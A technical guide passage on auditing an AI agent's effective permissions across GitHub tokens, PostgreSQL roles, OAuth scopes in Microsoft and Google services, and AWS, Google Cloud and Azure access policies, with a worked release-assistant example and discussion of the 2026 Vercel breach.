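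GitHub's server treats classic and fine-grained tokens differently, so the number of tools it shows is not a reliable guide to a token's permissions. With a classic token, the server reads the token's scopes and hides the tools they don't cover (GitHub, 2026). With a fine-grained token, it shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects requests that the token doesn't allow. Replacing a broad classic token with a narrow fine-grained one can therefore make the tool list longer while reducing what the agent can do. According to Glama, the server also shows every tool if it fails to read a classic token's scopes, for instance because of a network problem.

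The server's configuration affects the list too. Glama's *Server Configuration Guide*, another copy of a GitHub document, describes a read-only mode and settings for excluding individual tools. Read-only mode would remove the 16 tools that can write, but it would not change the token. If the release assistant has a shell, it could still write to GitHub with the copy of the token in its settings file.

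### Database passwords

A database login presents the same problem in different terms. In PostgreSQL, a login is a kind of role, and its permissions can come from three places: privileges on particular objects, such as `SELECT`, which allows it to read a table; membership in other roles, whose privileges it can use; and ownership of tables and other objects.

Ownership is easy to miss because nobody has to grant it. In PostgreSQL, whoever creates a table owns it, and the owner can delete it even if deletion isn't among the listed privileges. Many applications create their own tables during installation, so the application's login owns them. An agent that uses this login to run a few queries can also delete those tables. MySQL has no table owners and instead controls deletion with an ordinary privilege, `DROP`, which the reviewer can find among the login's grants.

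Suppose an agent has a PostgreSQL login called `reporting`, whose only direct privilege is to read the `orders` table. A developer later wants it to read several other tables and, to save time, makes it a member of `app`, the role that owns all of these tables, including `orders`. `reporting` can now delete `orders`, although its own privileges on that table haven't changed. A reviewer should check every role the login belongs to, directly or through another role, including any it can switch to but whose privileges it doesn't inherit automatically. If the login is a superuser, PostgreSQL skips almost all permission checks, and the agent can do nearly anything on the server.

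The connection string usually names one database, but it doesn't restrict the login to that database. By default, PostgreSQL also lets the login connect to the other ordinary databases on the same server, so the reviewer has to check its privileges in each of them.

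## OAuth grants

The release assistant's access to Google Drive comes from OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application access to an account without sharing the password. To work out what this access includes, the reviewer needs to know which scopes somebody approved, which operations those scopes allow, and whose files the assistant can perform those operations on.

### Consent, tokens and scopes

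An application that wants access sends the user to the provider's login page with a list of scopes. The provider shows the user the list and asks for approval, known in OAuth as consent. If the user agrees, the provider records a grant and issues tokens to the application.

The application sends an access token with each request. On Microsoft's platform, an access token works for about an hour. The application may also get a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. According to Microsoft, a refresh token is typically valid for 90 days, so it may still work after the job it was issued for is done. If the agent holds one, the reviewer shouldn't treat the access token's expiry as the end of the agent's access.

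An application does not always get the scopes it requests. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* describes an application that asks for email and calendar access from a user who wants to share only the calendar. The user can approve calendar access and refuse email access. The reviewer should therefore look up the granted scopes in the provider's records.

Decoding an access token may also miss some of the agent's permissions. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user approves access to Microsoft Graph (the API for mail, files, calendars and the company directory) and to Azure Key Vault, which stores secrets. Each token works with only one API, so the first contains only the Graph scopes, and the application can then request another for Key Vault. A reviewer who decoded only the first token would not know that the agent could access the user's secrets.

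### Delegated and application permissions

A delegated permission lets an application act for a signed-in user, but only in ways that both its scopes and the user's own permissions allow. An application permission lets the application act as itself, with no user present, so no user's permissions limit it.

The same name can refer to either kind. With `Files.Read.All` as a delegated permission, an application acting for a user called Tom can read the files that Tom can open. With `Files.Read.All` as an application permission, it can read every file in the organization, as Microsoft explains. Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application* gives a similar example for `User.ReadWrite.All`:

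| Kind of permission | Signed-in user | Profiles the application can change |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated | An administrator | Everyone's |
| Delegated | An ordinary employee | That employee's own |
| Application | None | Everyone's |

Microsoft's directory records a delegated grant as an `oAuth2PermissionGrant` and an application grant as an `appRoleAssignment`, so a reviewer can tell them apart. Microsoft also has a narrower type of grant, resource-specific consent, which can limit an application to a single team or chat in Microsoft Teams.

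`ReadWrite` in a permission's name normally includes creating and deleting, so a reviewer who reads it literally will miss the most destructive operations.

Consent records may not show all of an application's access. Microsoft notes that an application can also own resources or have an administrative role, and that a built-in directory role can give it access beyond Graph. The reviewer has to check ownership and roles separately.

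Microsoft explicitly blocks some high-risk Graph permissions for agents registered under its agent identity type. The block depends on that identity type, so a reviewer shouldn't assume it applies to an agent registered as an ordinary application, like the one in Okta's salary test.

### Administrator consent and domain-wide delegation

Ordinary employees can approve some delegated permissions for their own data. Only an administrator can approve application permissions and many of the more powerful delegated ones, such as `Directory.ReadWrite.All`, which allows changes to the company directory.

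An administrator can also approve delegated permissions for the whole organization. Employees then don't see a consent page for those permissions, although each person's own permissions still limit what the application can do on their behalf. The page is also skipped when the owner of an API approves an application in advance, which Microsoft calls preauthorization. So even if an employee correctly says they never approved an agent's access, the agent may still have it.

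Google Workspace, the company version of Gmail, Drive and Google's other office services, has a more powerful arrangement called domain-wide delegation. An administrator authorizes a service account to use certain scopes for any user in the organization. To get a token, the service account specifies the user it will act for, and that user does not have to approve anything.

As with ordinary delegated access, each token allows only what the named user may do. But whoever controls the service account chooses that user and can choose a different one for the next request. With a scope for reading Gmail, the service account can read every mailbox in the company, one user at a time. The reviewer should count all those mailboxes, even if the agent's software only names one employee.

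### Scopes that accumulate

A grant can expand each time a user approves something new. Suppose a user has let an application read mail, and later agrees when it asks to read contacts too. According to Microsoft, the next token contains both scopes if the application requests it with `.default`, which covers everything granted for that API.

A `.default` token includes scopes that were approved earlier, even if the application's registration no longer lists them. If the developers delete a mail permission from the registration, the grants of users who already approved it may still include it. The reviewer should check those grants as well as the registration.

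An application acting without a user has to use `.default` and can't request a subset of its permissions, so its token contains every application permission it has for that API. An agent with permission to read mail and change the directory has both permissions in every Graph token, even during a task that needs neither.

Public app listings are a poor substitute for these records. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, collected data on more than 8,000 Microsoft 365 applications but could find both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Incomplete disclosure doesn't necessarily explain all the rest, because some apps request no permissions and the researchers' automatic installation often failed. Listings for the same product can also differ. The Wikipedia app's Teams installation page showed some information about permissions, while its pages for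 Word and the Microsoft Marketplace showed none.

Once an application is installed, the company's own directory is a better source. Longo and colleagues installed 432 applications in a test organization and read their permissions from Microsoft's administration portal.

### From a vendor's table to a list of operations

Once the reviewer has the granted scopes, they need to find out what each one covers, because scope names can be misleading. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) compares scopes with the API methods (individual operations) they authorize. In Google Calendar, `events.readonly` sounds broader than `events.public.readonly` but works with fewer methods. In Outlook, the researchers found that `Mail.ReadWrite` does not include everything in `Mail.Read`.

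Vendors usually document scopes in the opposite direction from the one a reviewer needs. They list each operation with the scopes it accepts, and often any one of several scopes is enough. For example, Google lists both `drive` and `drive.file` among the scopes for working with labels on Drive files. Here is a simplified extract for seven other Drive operations and three scopes:

| Operation | Accepted scopes |
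|---|---|
| List files | `drive`, `drive.readonly`, `drive.file` |
| Read a file | `drive`, `drive.readonly`, `drive.file` |
| Edit a file | `drive`, `drive.file` |
| Delete a file | `drive`, `drive.file` |
| Share a file | `drive`, `drive.file` |
| List shared drives | `drive`, `drive.readonly` |
| Empty the trash | `drive` |

To invert the table, the reviewer goes through it row by row and adds each operation to the list of every scope in that row. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, writes $M(s)$ for the resulting set of operations that scope $s$ authorizes:

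| Scope $s$ | Operations in $M(s)$ | Number |
|---|---|---|
| `drive` | All of them | 7 |
| `drive.readonly` | List files, read a file, list shared drives | 3 |
| `drive.file` | List files, read, edit, delete or share a file | 5 |

A grant $F$ is a set of scopes, and it authorizes every operation that at least one of them covers:

$$A(F) = \bigcup_{s \in F} M(s)$$

If an application has both `drive.readonly` and `drive.file`, $A(F)$ contains six operations, because one scope allows three, the other allows five, and two are in both. The only operation missing is emptying the trash. The formula assumes that any one accepted scope is enough. If an operation requires two scopes together, the reviewer should include it only when the grant has both.

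The reviewer should invert the tables of all the vendor's APIs, because a scope can work outside the service it is named after. For example, Google's separate APIs for Docs and Sheets also accept the `drive` scope. Google publishes these tables in a machine-readable form, so a short script can invert them.

$A(F)$ lists operations but not resources. The pair of scopes above allows only one fewer operation than `drive`, but it is much narrower in practice. `drive.readonly` lets the application read all the user's files, while `drive.file` lets it edit only files that it created or that the user has opened with it. `drive` alone lets the application edit any file that the user can edit.

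### The release assistant's Drive grant

The release engineer who uses the assistant has approved the full `drive` scope. The engineer can open 12,000 files and edit 3,500 of them. The assistant's job is to write one release-notes document.

For each file $f$, let $U_f$ be the operations that the engineer may perform on it. Because this is a delegated grant:

$$\text{effective}(f) = A(F) \cap U_f$$

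The full scope covers both reading and editing, so only the engineer's own permissions limit these operations. The assistant can read all 12,000 files and edit 3,500, which leaves 8,500 that it can read but not edit. The alternatives look like this:

| Scope | Existing files the assistant can read | Existing files it can edit |
|---|---|---|
| `drive` | 12,000 | 3,500 |
| `drive.readonly` | 12,000 | 0 |
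| `drive.file`, after the engineer selects the release notes | 1 | 1 |

With the full scope, the assistant can read 11,999 files and edit 3,499 that have nothing to do with its job. The read-only scope would also be too broad, and it would be useless because the assistant couldn't write the notes.

Deletion and sharing need separate counts. The engineer may be able to edit a colleague's file without being allowed to delete it permanently. The assistant could still overwrite the file's contents, as on GitHub, although someone could probably restore them from Drive's version history. If the assistant can only read a file, it could still copy the text into a new document and share that document with anyone, unless the company restricts outside sharing.

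The reviewer can count the files the engineer can edit by listing files through the Drive API and checking the edit permission on each one. The list can leave out files that the engineer could open through a link but never has, and it leaves out files in shared drives unless the request includes an extra setting. A count of 12,000 may therefore be too low.

The per-file scope suits this job well. The forum post *Google Drive builtin app verification* quotes Google's definition, which covers new files and existing ones that the user opens with the application or shares through a file picker. The engineer would have to select the release notes only once. The assistant could still delete or share that document if the engineer is allowed to, and it could create new files, but it could not open the other 11,999 files.

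Google's *Requesting Minimum Scopes* tells developers to use the per-file scope when their features only involve users uploading, downloading or deleting specific files. Google's *Restricted Scopes* puts `drive.readonly`, which lets an application read every file, in the same restricted category as `drive`. In *Support Google Drive Integration Using Restricted drive.file OAuth Scope*, a customer of Asana, a project-management service, asks for the per-file scope and says that their organization blocks applications that request the full `drive` scope.

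The per-file scope is inconvenient if an agent has to search a whole Drive, because users won't want to select thousands of files. It also doesn't limit what the assistant writes in the release notes. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) argues that scopes cover kinds of operation but not details such as who receives a message, and proposes authorization tied to single tasks instead.

### Tasks without a single smallest grant

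For the release assistant, the per-file scope is clearly smaller than the full one, but other choices are harder. Suppose an agent needs to list and read some files that a user has selected. Either `drive.readonly` or `drive.file` would be enough. The read-only scope also lets the agent list shared drives, while the per-file scope also lets it edit, delete and share files. Neither scope allows every operation the other does, so comparing their operations can't settle which is smaller.

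Xu studied how often this happens. A grant $F$ is sufficient for a task $T$ if it authorizes every operation the task requires, or $T \subseteq A(F)$. A sufficient grant is minimal if no other sufficient grant authorizes a strict subset of its operations. A task has a single smallest grant only if all of its minimal grants authorize the same operations.

Xu used tables published by Microsoft and Google. The Microsoft data contained 22,305 bindings for Graph, each linking an operation at a particular address to the permissions it accepts. The Google data covered 23,852 methods in 517 APIs, and 46% of the methods accepted more than one scope.

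Xu generated the tasks from the tables, not from the activity of deployed agents. For Graph, a task was a group of 2 to 12 operations whose addresses began with the same two parts. For Google, a task was all the methods for one resource, if it had 2 to 25 of them. Xu also generated tasks by drawing two, three or five methods at random from the same Google API.

| Source of tasks | Tasks | Share with no single smallest grant |
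|---|---|---|
| Graph, delegated, work accounts | 493 | 29.8% |
| Graph, application permissions | 450 | 30.7% |
| Graph, delegated, personal accounts | 24 | 33.3% |
| Google, one resource | 2,822 | 3.2% |
| Google, random methods | 25,020 | 3.4–4.0% |

These results show that the problem is common in Graph's permission tables and much rarer in Google's, but not how often a working agent runs into it. An agent that does the same three things every day might encounter it every time or never. The figure for personal accounts also comes from only 24 tasks.

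Reading project information in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, is a good example. Two scopes are sufficient and minimal:

| Scope | Methods | Services | Methods that change something |
|---|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 10 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 27 | 61 |

A company worried about confidential data might prefer `bigquery`, while one worried about damage might prefer the read-only scope. Xu mostly identifies changes by the type of web request, so some of the 61 methods in the "read-only" scope may be harmless. Of all the Google pairs like this one, 28.7% changed order depending on which of four measures Xu used: how many operations the grant allows, how many of those change something, how many services it covers, or whether it includes administrative functions. For Graph work accounts and application permissions, the shares were 23.4% and 15.7%.

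Two minimal grants for the same task can differ greatly in how many operations they cover. One permission for editing a Teams channel message covers 6 operations, and another covers 265. The typical gap is smaller. Among the distinct sets of competing grants, the broadest grant covered a median of 2 times as many operations as the narrowest for Google's resource tasks, and 3.6 times as many for Graph work accounts.

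Microsoft rates almost every Graph permission from 1 to 4, but the ratings often don't help to compare permissions. Microsoft gave both permissions the same level in 67.4% of the competing pairs for work accounts and 74.4% of those for application permissions. This is partly because the scale is coarse. Even when one grant clearly contained another, both had the same level about 61% of the time.

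Xu's most striking example is less convincing. Two permissions for managing OAuth grants both have level 4, although one covers 355 operations and the other 11. The number of operations is misleading here, because the permission that covers 11 lets an application create permission grants, which could give it or another application more access. A high rating for both therefore seems reasonable.

Xu also tested six frontier language models. In the first test, every grant the models could choose from was minimal. When the models saw only the names of the permissions, they picked the grant with the fewest operations 54.6% of the time. When Xu told them how many operations each grant covered, the share rose to 79.9%.

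The second test mixed minimal grants with larger ones for 285 Graph tasks, giving 1,708 decisions. The models chose a minimal grant 99% of the time but the one with the fewest operations only 74.1% of the time. In 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good as the chosen one on all four measures and better on at least one. These conditions are easier than those an agent would normally face, because the models chose from a list of sufficient grants. A working agent might have to write its own request, and could ask for too much, too little or a scope that doesn't exist.

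Xu recommends showing the alternatives to the person who approves a grant, and it is sensible for a reviewer to do the same. If either of two scopes would work, the owner of the data should decide whether broad read access or narrower write access is riskier.

### MiniScope's search for a minimal set

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, automatically chooses a set of scopes for an agent. It looks up which scopes each API call in the agent's plan accepts and finds the least permissive set that covers every call. The user then decides whether to approve that set.

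Let $x_s$ be 1 if the system selects scope $s$ and 0 otherwise, and let $c(s)$ be the scope's cost. In simplified form, the problem is:

$$\min \sum_s c(s)x_s \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s:\,o \in M(s)} x_s \geq 1 \text{ for every } o \in T$$

The condition means that every operation $o$ in the task must be covered by at least one selected scope. Picking the narrowest scope for each operation may not give the optimal set, because one slightly broader scope can cover several operations. This matters in practice because 24 of the 37 Google Calendar methods examined can be authorized in more than one way.

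Zhu and colleagues' MiniScope ranks scopes by how many methods each one covers, with fewer being better, and ignores how many resources each one opens. In the small Drive table, `drive.readonly` covers three methods and `drive.file` covers five, so MiniScope would choose `drive.readonly` for a task that only lists and reads files. For the release engineer, this opens 12,000 files, even if the task needs only one.

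The developers can change the cost rule, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the details of each call to restrict resources as well. But any such rule requires deciding which risks matter more. Xu points out that MiniScope doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. MiniScope also adds the costs of selected scopes even if they cover some of the same methods, so the set with the lowest total cost may not have the smallest $A(F)$.

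Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on synthetic tasks for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and compared its choices with those of five language models. They report that the three commercial models chose the optimal set of permissions 70–83% of the time, and the two open models 20–34%. "Optimal" means best under MiniScope's own rule, so some of the choices counted as mistakes may have been reasonable alternatives.

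More usefully for a reviewer, the researchers also compared the permissions that ChatGPT's and Claude's connectors requested with the tools those connectors offered. Six connectors requested more than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes covering 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra permissions let it change and delete emails, although its interface offered only reading. Claude's Google Drive connector had an optional scope that let it change and delete files, although it was advertised only for reading them. These findings date from 2025, and the connectors may have changed since.

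The agent can't use these extra permissions through the connector's tools, but somebody who steals the connector's token could.

### The Vercel breach

In April 2026, Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, disclosed a breach that began with tokens held by Context.ai, an AI company. Context.ai had launched a service in June 2025 whose AI agents helped users make documents and presentations. Users could also let the agents act in other applications, such as Google Workspace.

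Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) says that an intruder got into the company's AWS environment in March and probably took OAuth tokens belonging to some of its users. The intruder then appears to have used one to access Vercel's Google Workspace. At least one Vercel employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. According to Context.ai, Vercel's own settings seem to have let the employee do this.

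According to Vercel (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there, the attacker moved through Vercel's systems and decrypted customers' environment variables.

| What the attacker reached | What made it possible |
|---|---|
| Data in the employee's Google Workspace account | The OAuth grant to Context.ai |
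| Control of that Google account | Neither company explains this step |
| The employee's Vercel account | Control of the Google account |
| Customers' environment variables | The Vercel account and further movement through Vercel's systems |

On its own, the OAuth grant allowed at most the actions that its scopes covered and that the employee could take in Google Workspace. Neither company lists the scopes, and "Allow All" is not the name of a scope. It could mean every scope that Context.ai's application requested, which would not necessarily cover everything in the account.

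An ordinary token for reading mail or files doesn't give its holder control of the whole account, but it can help them get it. For instance, someone who can read a user's mail can also read password-reset messages. This may explain the takeover, but neither statement confirms it.

Field Effect's *Vercel confirms supply-chain breach linked to third-party AI tool* (2026) says that the attacker used "valid OAuth permissions" to move into Vercel's internal systems. Vercel's later, more specific description places the account takeover between the use of those permissions and the move into internal systems. This matters to a reviewer because the grant's effective permissions would have included the employee's Google data but not Vercel's customer variables, which belong on the list of reachable permissions.

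Vercel also limited what the attacker could read by letting customers mark environment variables as "sensitive", which prevents anyone from reading their values later. Field Effect reported on April 20 that Vercel had no evidence that the attacker had obtained the value of any marked variable. The exposed variables were ones customers had not marked, though some may have contained important credentials.

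Context.ai says Vercel was not its customer, so a list of the AI products Vercel had bought would not have included the grant. But Google Workspace administrators can see which outside applications their employees have authorized. Vercel published the identifier of Context.ai's application so that other companies could check whether any of their employees had approved it.

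## Cloud service accounts and roles

The release assistant uploads files to AWS through a role. The temporary credentials it gets for that role don't include a readable list of what they allow. The permissions come from policies, which different people may have attached to the role, a storage bucket, the AWS account or the company's organization (a group of accounts the company manages together). The reviewer has to collect these policies and combine them the way AWS does.

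On AWS, a role is a principal. On Google Cloud and on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, it is a bundle of permissions.

### How AWS decides a request

AWS has six kinds of policy that matter here:

| Policy | What it applies to | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Identity policy | A user, group or role | Adds permissions |
| Resource policy | One resource, such as a bucket | Adds permissions |
| Service control policy (SCP) | The principals in an organization's accounts | Only cuts |
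| Resource control policy (RCP) | The resources in an organization's accounts, whoever is calling | Only cuts |
| Permissions boundary | One user or role | Only cuts |
| Session policy | One set of temporary credentials | Only cuts |

Any of these can also contain explicit denials. AWS (2025) describes the order of evaluation in a draft edition of its documentation for its European cloud, and AWS's main site gives a shorter version of the same rules. When a role makes a request within its own account, AWS goes through these steps:

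1. It searches all the applicable policies for an explicit denial. A single one is enough for AWS to refuse the request.
2. It checks the organization's RCPs and then its SCPs. Where an organization uses them, both have to allow the request.
3. It checks the resource policy, if the resource has one. In some cases an allow here settles the decision.
4. It checks the role's identity policies. If neither these nor the resource policy allow the request, AWS refuses it.
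5. It checks the permissions boundary, if the role has one.
6. It checks the session policy, if the software that requested the credentials supplied one.

The account's root user doesn't need an allow, because it starts with full access.

A policy that can only limit permissions may still contain the word "Allow", which is easy to misread. If a boundary allows all operations on S3, AWS's file storage service, the role still can't use S3 until another policy grants it access. A policy can also grant access that another policy blocks. Barking Iguana's blog post *How IAM Policy Evaluation Actually Works* describes a user with AWS's AdministratorAccess policy who can't create an access key because an SCP denies it.

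For most requests within one account, these steps follow the general rule for effective permissions:

$$\text{effective} = \big((I \cup R) \cap B \cap S \cap O\big) \setminus D$$

$I$ is what the identity policies allow, and $R$ is what the resource policy allows. $B$ is the boundary, $S$ is the session policy, $O$ is the organization's limits, and $D$ is the explicit denials. A missing boundary, session policy or organization limit removes no permissions.

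The order of the steps rarely changes the result, because a request normally has to pass every limit. Resource policies are the exception. Suppose a role has a boundary that allows only reading, and a bucket policy lets the role delete files. The boundary still blocks deletion. But if the bucket policy names the agent's current session instead of the role, the agent can delete files despite the boundary, and a session policy wouldn't stop it either. The same applies to boundaries on IAM users, which are AWS identities that can have long-lived keys. A reviewer who finds a strict boundary therefore still has to read the resource policies.

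The union of $I$ and $R$ also means that naming one user in a bucket policy doesn't keep other people out. An example in AWS's *Policy evaluation for requests within a single account* (2025) wrongly describes a bucket policy that allows a user called Carlos as specifying that "only" he can access the bucket. The same page explains that a request succeeds if either kind of policy allows it, so anyone else in the account whose identity policy covers the bucket can use it too. An administrator who wants to exclude them needs an explicit denial.

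### Requests between accounts

If a role in one account tries to use a resource in another, AWS evaluates the request once in each account, and both evaluations have to allow it. The identity policy and the resource policy are then both necessary, so the union becomes an intersection:

$$\text{effective} = (I \cap R \cap B \cap S \cap O) \setminus D$$

Here $O$ contains the SCPs that apply to the role and the RCPs that apply to the resource, while $D$ contains the denials in both accounts.

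AWS's *Cross-account policy evaluation logic* gives the example of a role called `Demo`, whose identity policy allows `s3:*Object*`, which includes deletion, on the files in a production bucket. The bucket belongs to another account, and its policy allows the role to read, write, replicate and restore files. The role can therefore create and edit files but not delete them. If the role and the bucket were in the same account, the identity policy alone would let the role delete the files.

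A reviewer who has only the agent's side of a cross-account arrangement can work out the most the agent could do. The reviewer also needs the other account's policy to find out what the agent can do now.

Some resources need an explicit allow in their own policy, even when the request comes from the same account. The main examples are encryption keys in AWS's Key Management Service and roles that another principal tries to assume.

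### Google Cloud and Azure

Google Cloud uses different names for similar parts. Google Cloud describes three stages:

1. Principal access boundary policies establish whether the principal is eligible to use the resource at all.
2. Deny policies block particular permissions.
3. Allow policies, which assign roles to principals, have to supply the permission.

Google adds that its system evaluates all of these at once, and that the stages are only a helpful way to think about the process.

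According to Microsoft's *What is Azure role-based access control (Azure RBAC)?*, Azure also checks for denials first and refuses the request if a deny assignment applies. It then adds together the principal's roles for that resource, subtracts each role's listed exceptions from that role, and checks any conditions.

### Inherited permissions

A resource's own policy may be only a small part of what the reviewer needs, because policies can come from higher levels.

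| Cloud | Direction of inheritance | What comes down |
|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | Organization, folder, project, resource | Grants and denials |
| Azure | Management group, subscription, resource group, resource | Grants and denials |
| AWS | Organization, groups of accounts, account | Limits and denials only |

On Google Cloud, a role assigned on a folder also applies to every project in the folder and every resource in those projects. The permissions on a resource are the union of those granted by its own allow policy and by all the allow policies above it. Google Cloud gives the example of log buckets, which can't have their own allow policies. To let someone write to a log bucket, an administrator assigns them a role on the project that contains it. A reviewer who looked for a policy on the bucket would find none, even though the person can write to it.

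Azure works similarly, as Microsoft's *Understand scope for Azure RBAC* explains. (Microsoft calls the level at which an administrator assigns a role its "scope", which is unrelated to the scopes on a token.) A narrow role at a lower level doesn't cancel a broad one above it. If an agent has the Contributor role on a subscription and the Reader role on one resource group, it is still a Contributor in that resource group. Somebody who saw only the Reader assignment could easily think the agent had read-only access there.

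A service control policy (SCP) attached at the top of an AWS organization can take permissions away from every account below, but the organization doesn't pass down grants. A role gets its grants from its own identity policies and from resource policies.

An identity can also get permissions from groups. An AWS user inherits the policies of every group it belongs to. AWS groups contain only users, so a role inherits no policies from them. If the release assistant used a user's access key, the reviewer would have to check that user's groups. Azure also counts indirect membership, so if an agent's identity is in a group called `build`, and `build` is in a group called `platform`, the agent gets the roles of both groups.

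The reviewer may not be allowed to see the higher levels. Google Cloud's *Using resource hierarchy for access control* lists separate permissions for viewing the policies inherited from an organization, a folder and a project. AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* tells users to contact the organization's administrator to find out if an SCP or RCP is blocking a request. The reviewer should mark any level they can't see as "unknown". On Google Cloud and Azure, the missing level may add permissions. On AWS, it can only remove them, so leaving it out may make the list too long but won't make it miss a permission.

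### Expanding wildcards

A policy can have wildcards in both its operations and its resources, so the reviewer often has to expand both. To expand a wildcard in the operations, the reviewer compares the pattern with the provider's published list of operations. Microsoft's *Understand Azure role definitions* expands `Microsoft.CostManagement/exports/*`, which covers scheduled exports of billing data, into five actions: `action`, `read`, `write`, `delete` and `run/action`.

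AWS publishes a list of actions for each service, along with the kinds of resource that each action works on. The reviewer should:

1. Find every action that matches the pattern.
2. Check which kind of resource each action works on, and drop any action that can't apply to the resources in the policy.
3. List the existing resources whose names match the resource pattern.
4. Pair the remaining actions with those resources, and write the date on the result.

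The second step matters because `s3:*` includes operations on the whole account, such as listing all its buckets. A policy that grants `s3:*` on only some of the buckets doesn't allow those operations.

The third step is harder than it looks because a pattern can match more resources than its description suggests. AWS gives each resource a full name called an ARN. A bucket's ARN ends with the bucket's name, and a file's ARN adds a slash and the file's name. In AWS's single-account example, Carlos tries to save a file to a bucket with "logs" in its name. A denial on `arn:aws:s3:::*log*` stops him, even though the pattern has no slash, because an asterisk can match slashes too. AWS describes the denial as covering buckets with "log" in their names, but it should also stop Carlos from uploading a file called `catalog.pdf` to his own bucket, since "catalog" contains "log".

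An asterisk in an allow policy can match more than the policy's author intended, such as several buckets instead of one, or files as well as buckets.

On Google Cloud, the reviewer usually expands a role instead of a wildcard. The command `gcloud iam roles describe` prints a role's permissions in the form `service.resource.verb`, such as `compute.instances.stop`. The AWS console summarizes each policy, grouping its actions by access level. According to an old AWS announcement, *New Features for IAM Policy Summaries*, the summary can also show the services and actions that the policy doesn't grant. The reviewer can use it to check an expansion quickly, but each summary covers only one policy.

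### Rules that allow everything except a list

Policies can also specify actions by exclusion. On AWS, `NotAction` matches every action except the ones in its list. AWS's *IAM JSON policy elements* explains that a statement combining `NotAction` with "Allow" permits every unlisted action that can apply to the statement's resources.

Trend Micro's *IAM Policies with Effect Allow and NotAction* has this example, which it rates as high risk:

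```
"Effect": "Allow",
"NotAction": "s3:DeleteBucket",
"Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::*"
```

Whoever wrote such a rule may have wanted to protect the buckets, but it allows the holder to delete every file in them, because deleting a file is a different action from deleting a bucket. The rule will also allow any S3 operation on buckets or files that AWS adds later.

This rule is at least limited to S3 resources. A role that may do everything except `iam:*` on all resources can use every AWS service other than IAM, which manages users, roles and policies. When AWS launches a new service, the role can use it from the first day, without anyone at the company changing the policy. A role with `s3:*` also gains permissions over time, but only when AWS adds operations to S3.

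To expand an "everything except" rule, the reviewer has to take the provider's complete list and remove the exceptions, so the result will be out of date if the list is.

Excluding an action from a rule doesn't deny it either. In Trend Micro's example, the rule doesn't grant bucket deletion, but another policy still could. The same is true in Azure. Its Contributor role allows `*`, which covers all management actions, including ones that Microsoft adds later. The role's `NotActions` property excludes a few, mainly those for giving other people access. Microsoft says `NotActions` "is not a deny rule", so a second role can still grant the principal the excluded actions.

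`NotAction` has the opposite effect in a denial. A rule that denies everything except S3 automatically blocks new services, but it doesn't grant access to S3, which needs a separate allow. The matching element for resources is `NotResource`. In an AWS example, it denies a payroll team access to all S3 resources except one folder, and the denial also covers any bucket the company creates later.

### Broad roles and default service accounts

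Google Cloud's broadest roles are Owner, Editor and Viewer, which predate its current access system. It now also has newer equivalents called Admin, Writer and Reader. The Editor role can create and delete resources in most Google Cloud services, although its name suggests only changing existing ones.

Printing the permissions of an older role (Owner, Editor or Viewer) doesn't show everything the role allows. Some services, including Cloud Storage and BigQuery, give extra permissions to anyone who holds one of these roles. The reviewer has to check for these extra permissions in each service.

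Google also maintains hundreds of narrower predefined roles and updates their permissions when it adds features. A custom role changes only when the customer changes it, which makes it easier to keep an accurate list of the agent's permissions, but the customer has to maintain the role.

Azure's Owner role allows all management actions, but these don't automatically include access to the data inside a resource. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alice owns a subscription and can delete a storage container, but by default she can't read the files in it. She can get that access by first retrieving the storage account's access keys, so reading the files is a reachable permission.

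An agent may have one of these broad roles because nobody chose anything narrower. When a company starts using Google's virtual machines in a project, Google creates a default service account. Machines that people create through the console or the command-line tool run as this account unless the person creating them specifies otherwise. Depending on the organization's settings, Google may give the account the Editor role on the whole project. Google Cloud strongly recommends turning off this automatic grant, and organizations created after May 3, 2024 have it turned off by default. Turning it off doesn't remove the role from accounts that already have it.

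An agent on an older virtual machine may be able to delete databases and other machines throughout the project, although its own setup lists no credentials or roles. The reviewer should look up the service account attached to the machine and then find all of that account's roles. Several machines can share one service account, so the agent also gets any role that someone adds to the account for another program.

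According to Google Cloud, the default service account for its build service could have unnecessarily broad permissions, such as access to any storage bucket in the project. In May and June 2024, Google changed which account new projects use for builds.

### Access scopes on Google virtual machines

Older Google machines may also have access scopes, which limit what programs on the machine can do with the service account. The default scopes on a new machine include reading from Cloud Storage and writing logs, but not changing files in Cloud Storage.

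In an example from Google, a service account has a role that lets it manage stored files, but the machine's scope allows only reading. Google's command-line tool and client libraries can then read files but not change them. If somebody replaces the scope with the full `cloud-platform` scope, the same tools can change and delete files, even though the role is the same.

Access scopes don't apply to gRPC, another way for programs to call Google's services. The reviewer should list everything that the roles allow and note which operations the scopes block for ordinary tools, because an agent that can write and run its own programs could still perform those operations through gRPC.

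Google now recommends giving the machine the full scope and controlling access through roles. This is sensible because it leaves only one place to check. But an administrator who broadens the scope has to restrict the role at the same time. If the default account keeps the Editor role, the agent loses the main limit on its access.

### Conditions

In its guidance on agents, AWS recommends conditions that restrict roles by region, resource tag, time window and source network. (A tag is a label that an administrator puts on a resource, such as `env=staging`.) Google Cloud also supports conditions based on the resource and the time of the request. However, some Google services don't accept conditions, according to Google Cloud's *Understanding allow policies*, and Owner, Editor and Viewer assignments can't have them.

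The reviewer should copy each condition into the list of permissions. Suppose an agent may restart servers with the tag `env=staging`, but only from the company's own network and only between midnight and 4 a.m. "Can restart servers" would be too broad. A reviewer who tried a restart from a laptop in the afternoon would get a refusal and might conclude that the agent can't restart anything. The entry should look like this:

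| Operation | Resource | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Restart a server | Any server tagged `env=staging` | From the company network, midnight to 4 a.m. |

Denials can have conditions too. If a policy denies deletion to anyone outside the company network, and the agent runs inside that network, the denial has no effect on the agent. A list that marked deletion as "denied" would understate the agent's access, which is more dangerous than overstating it.

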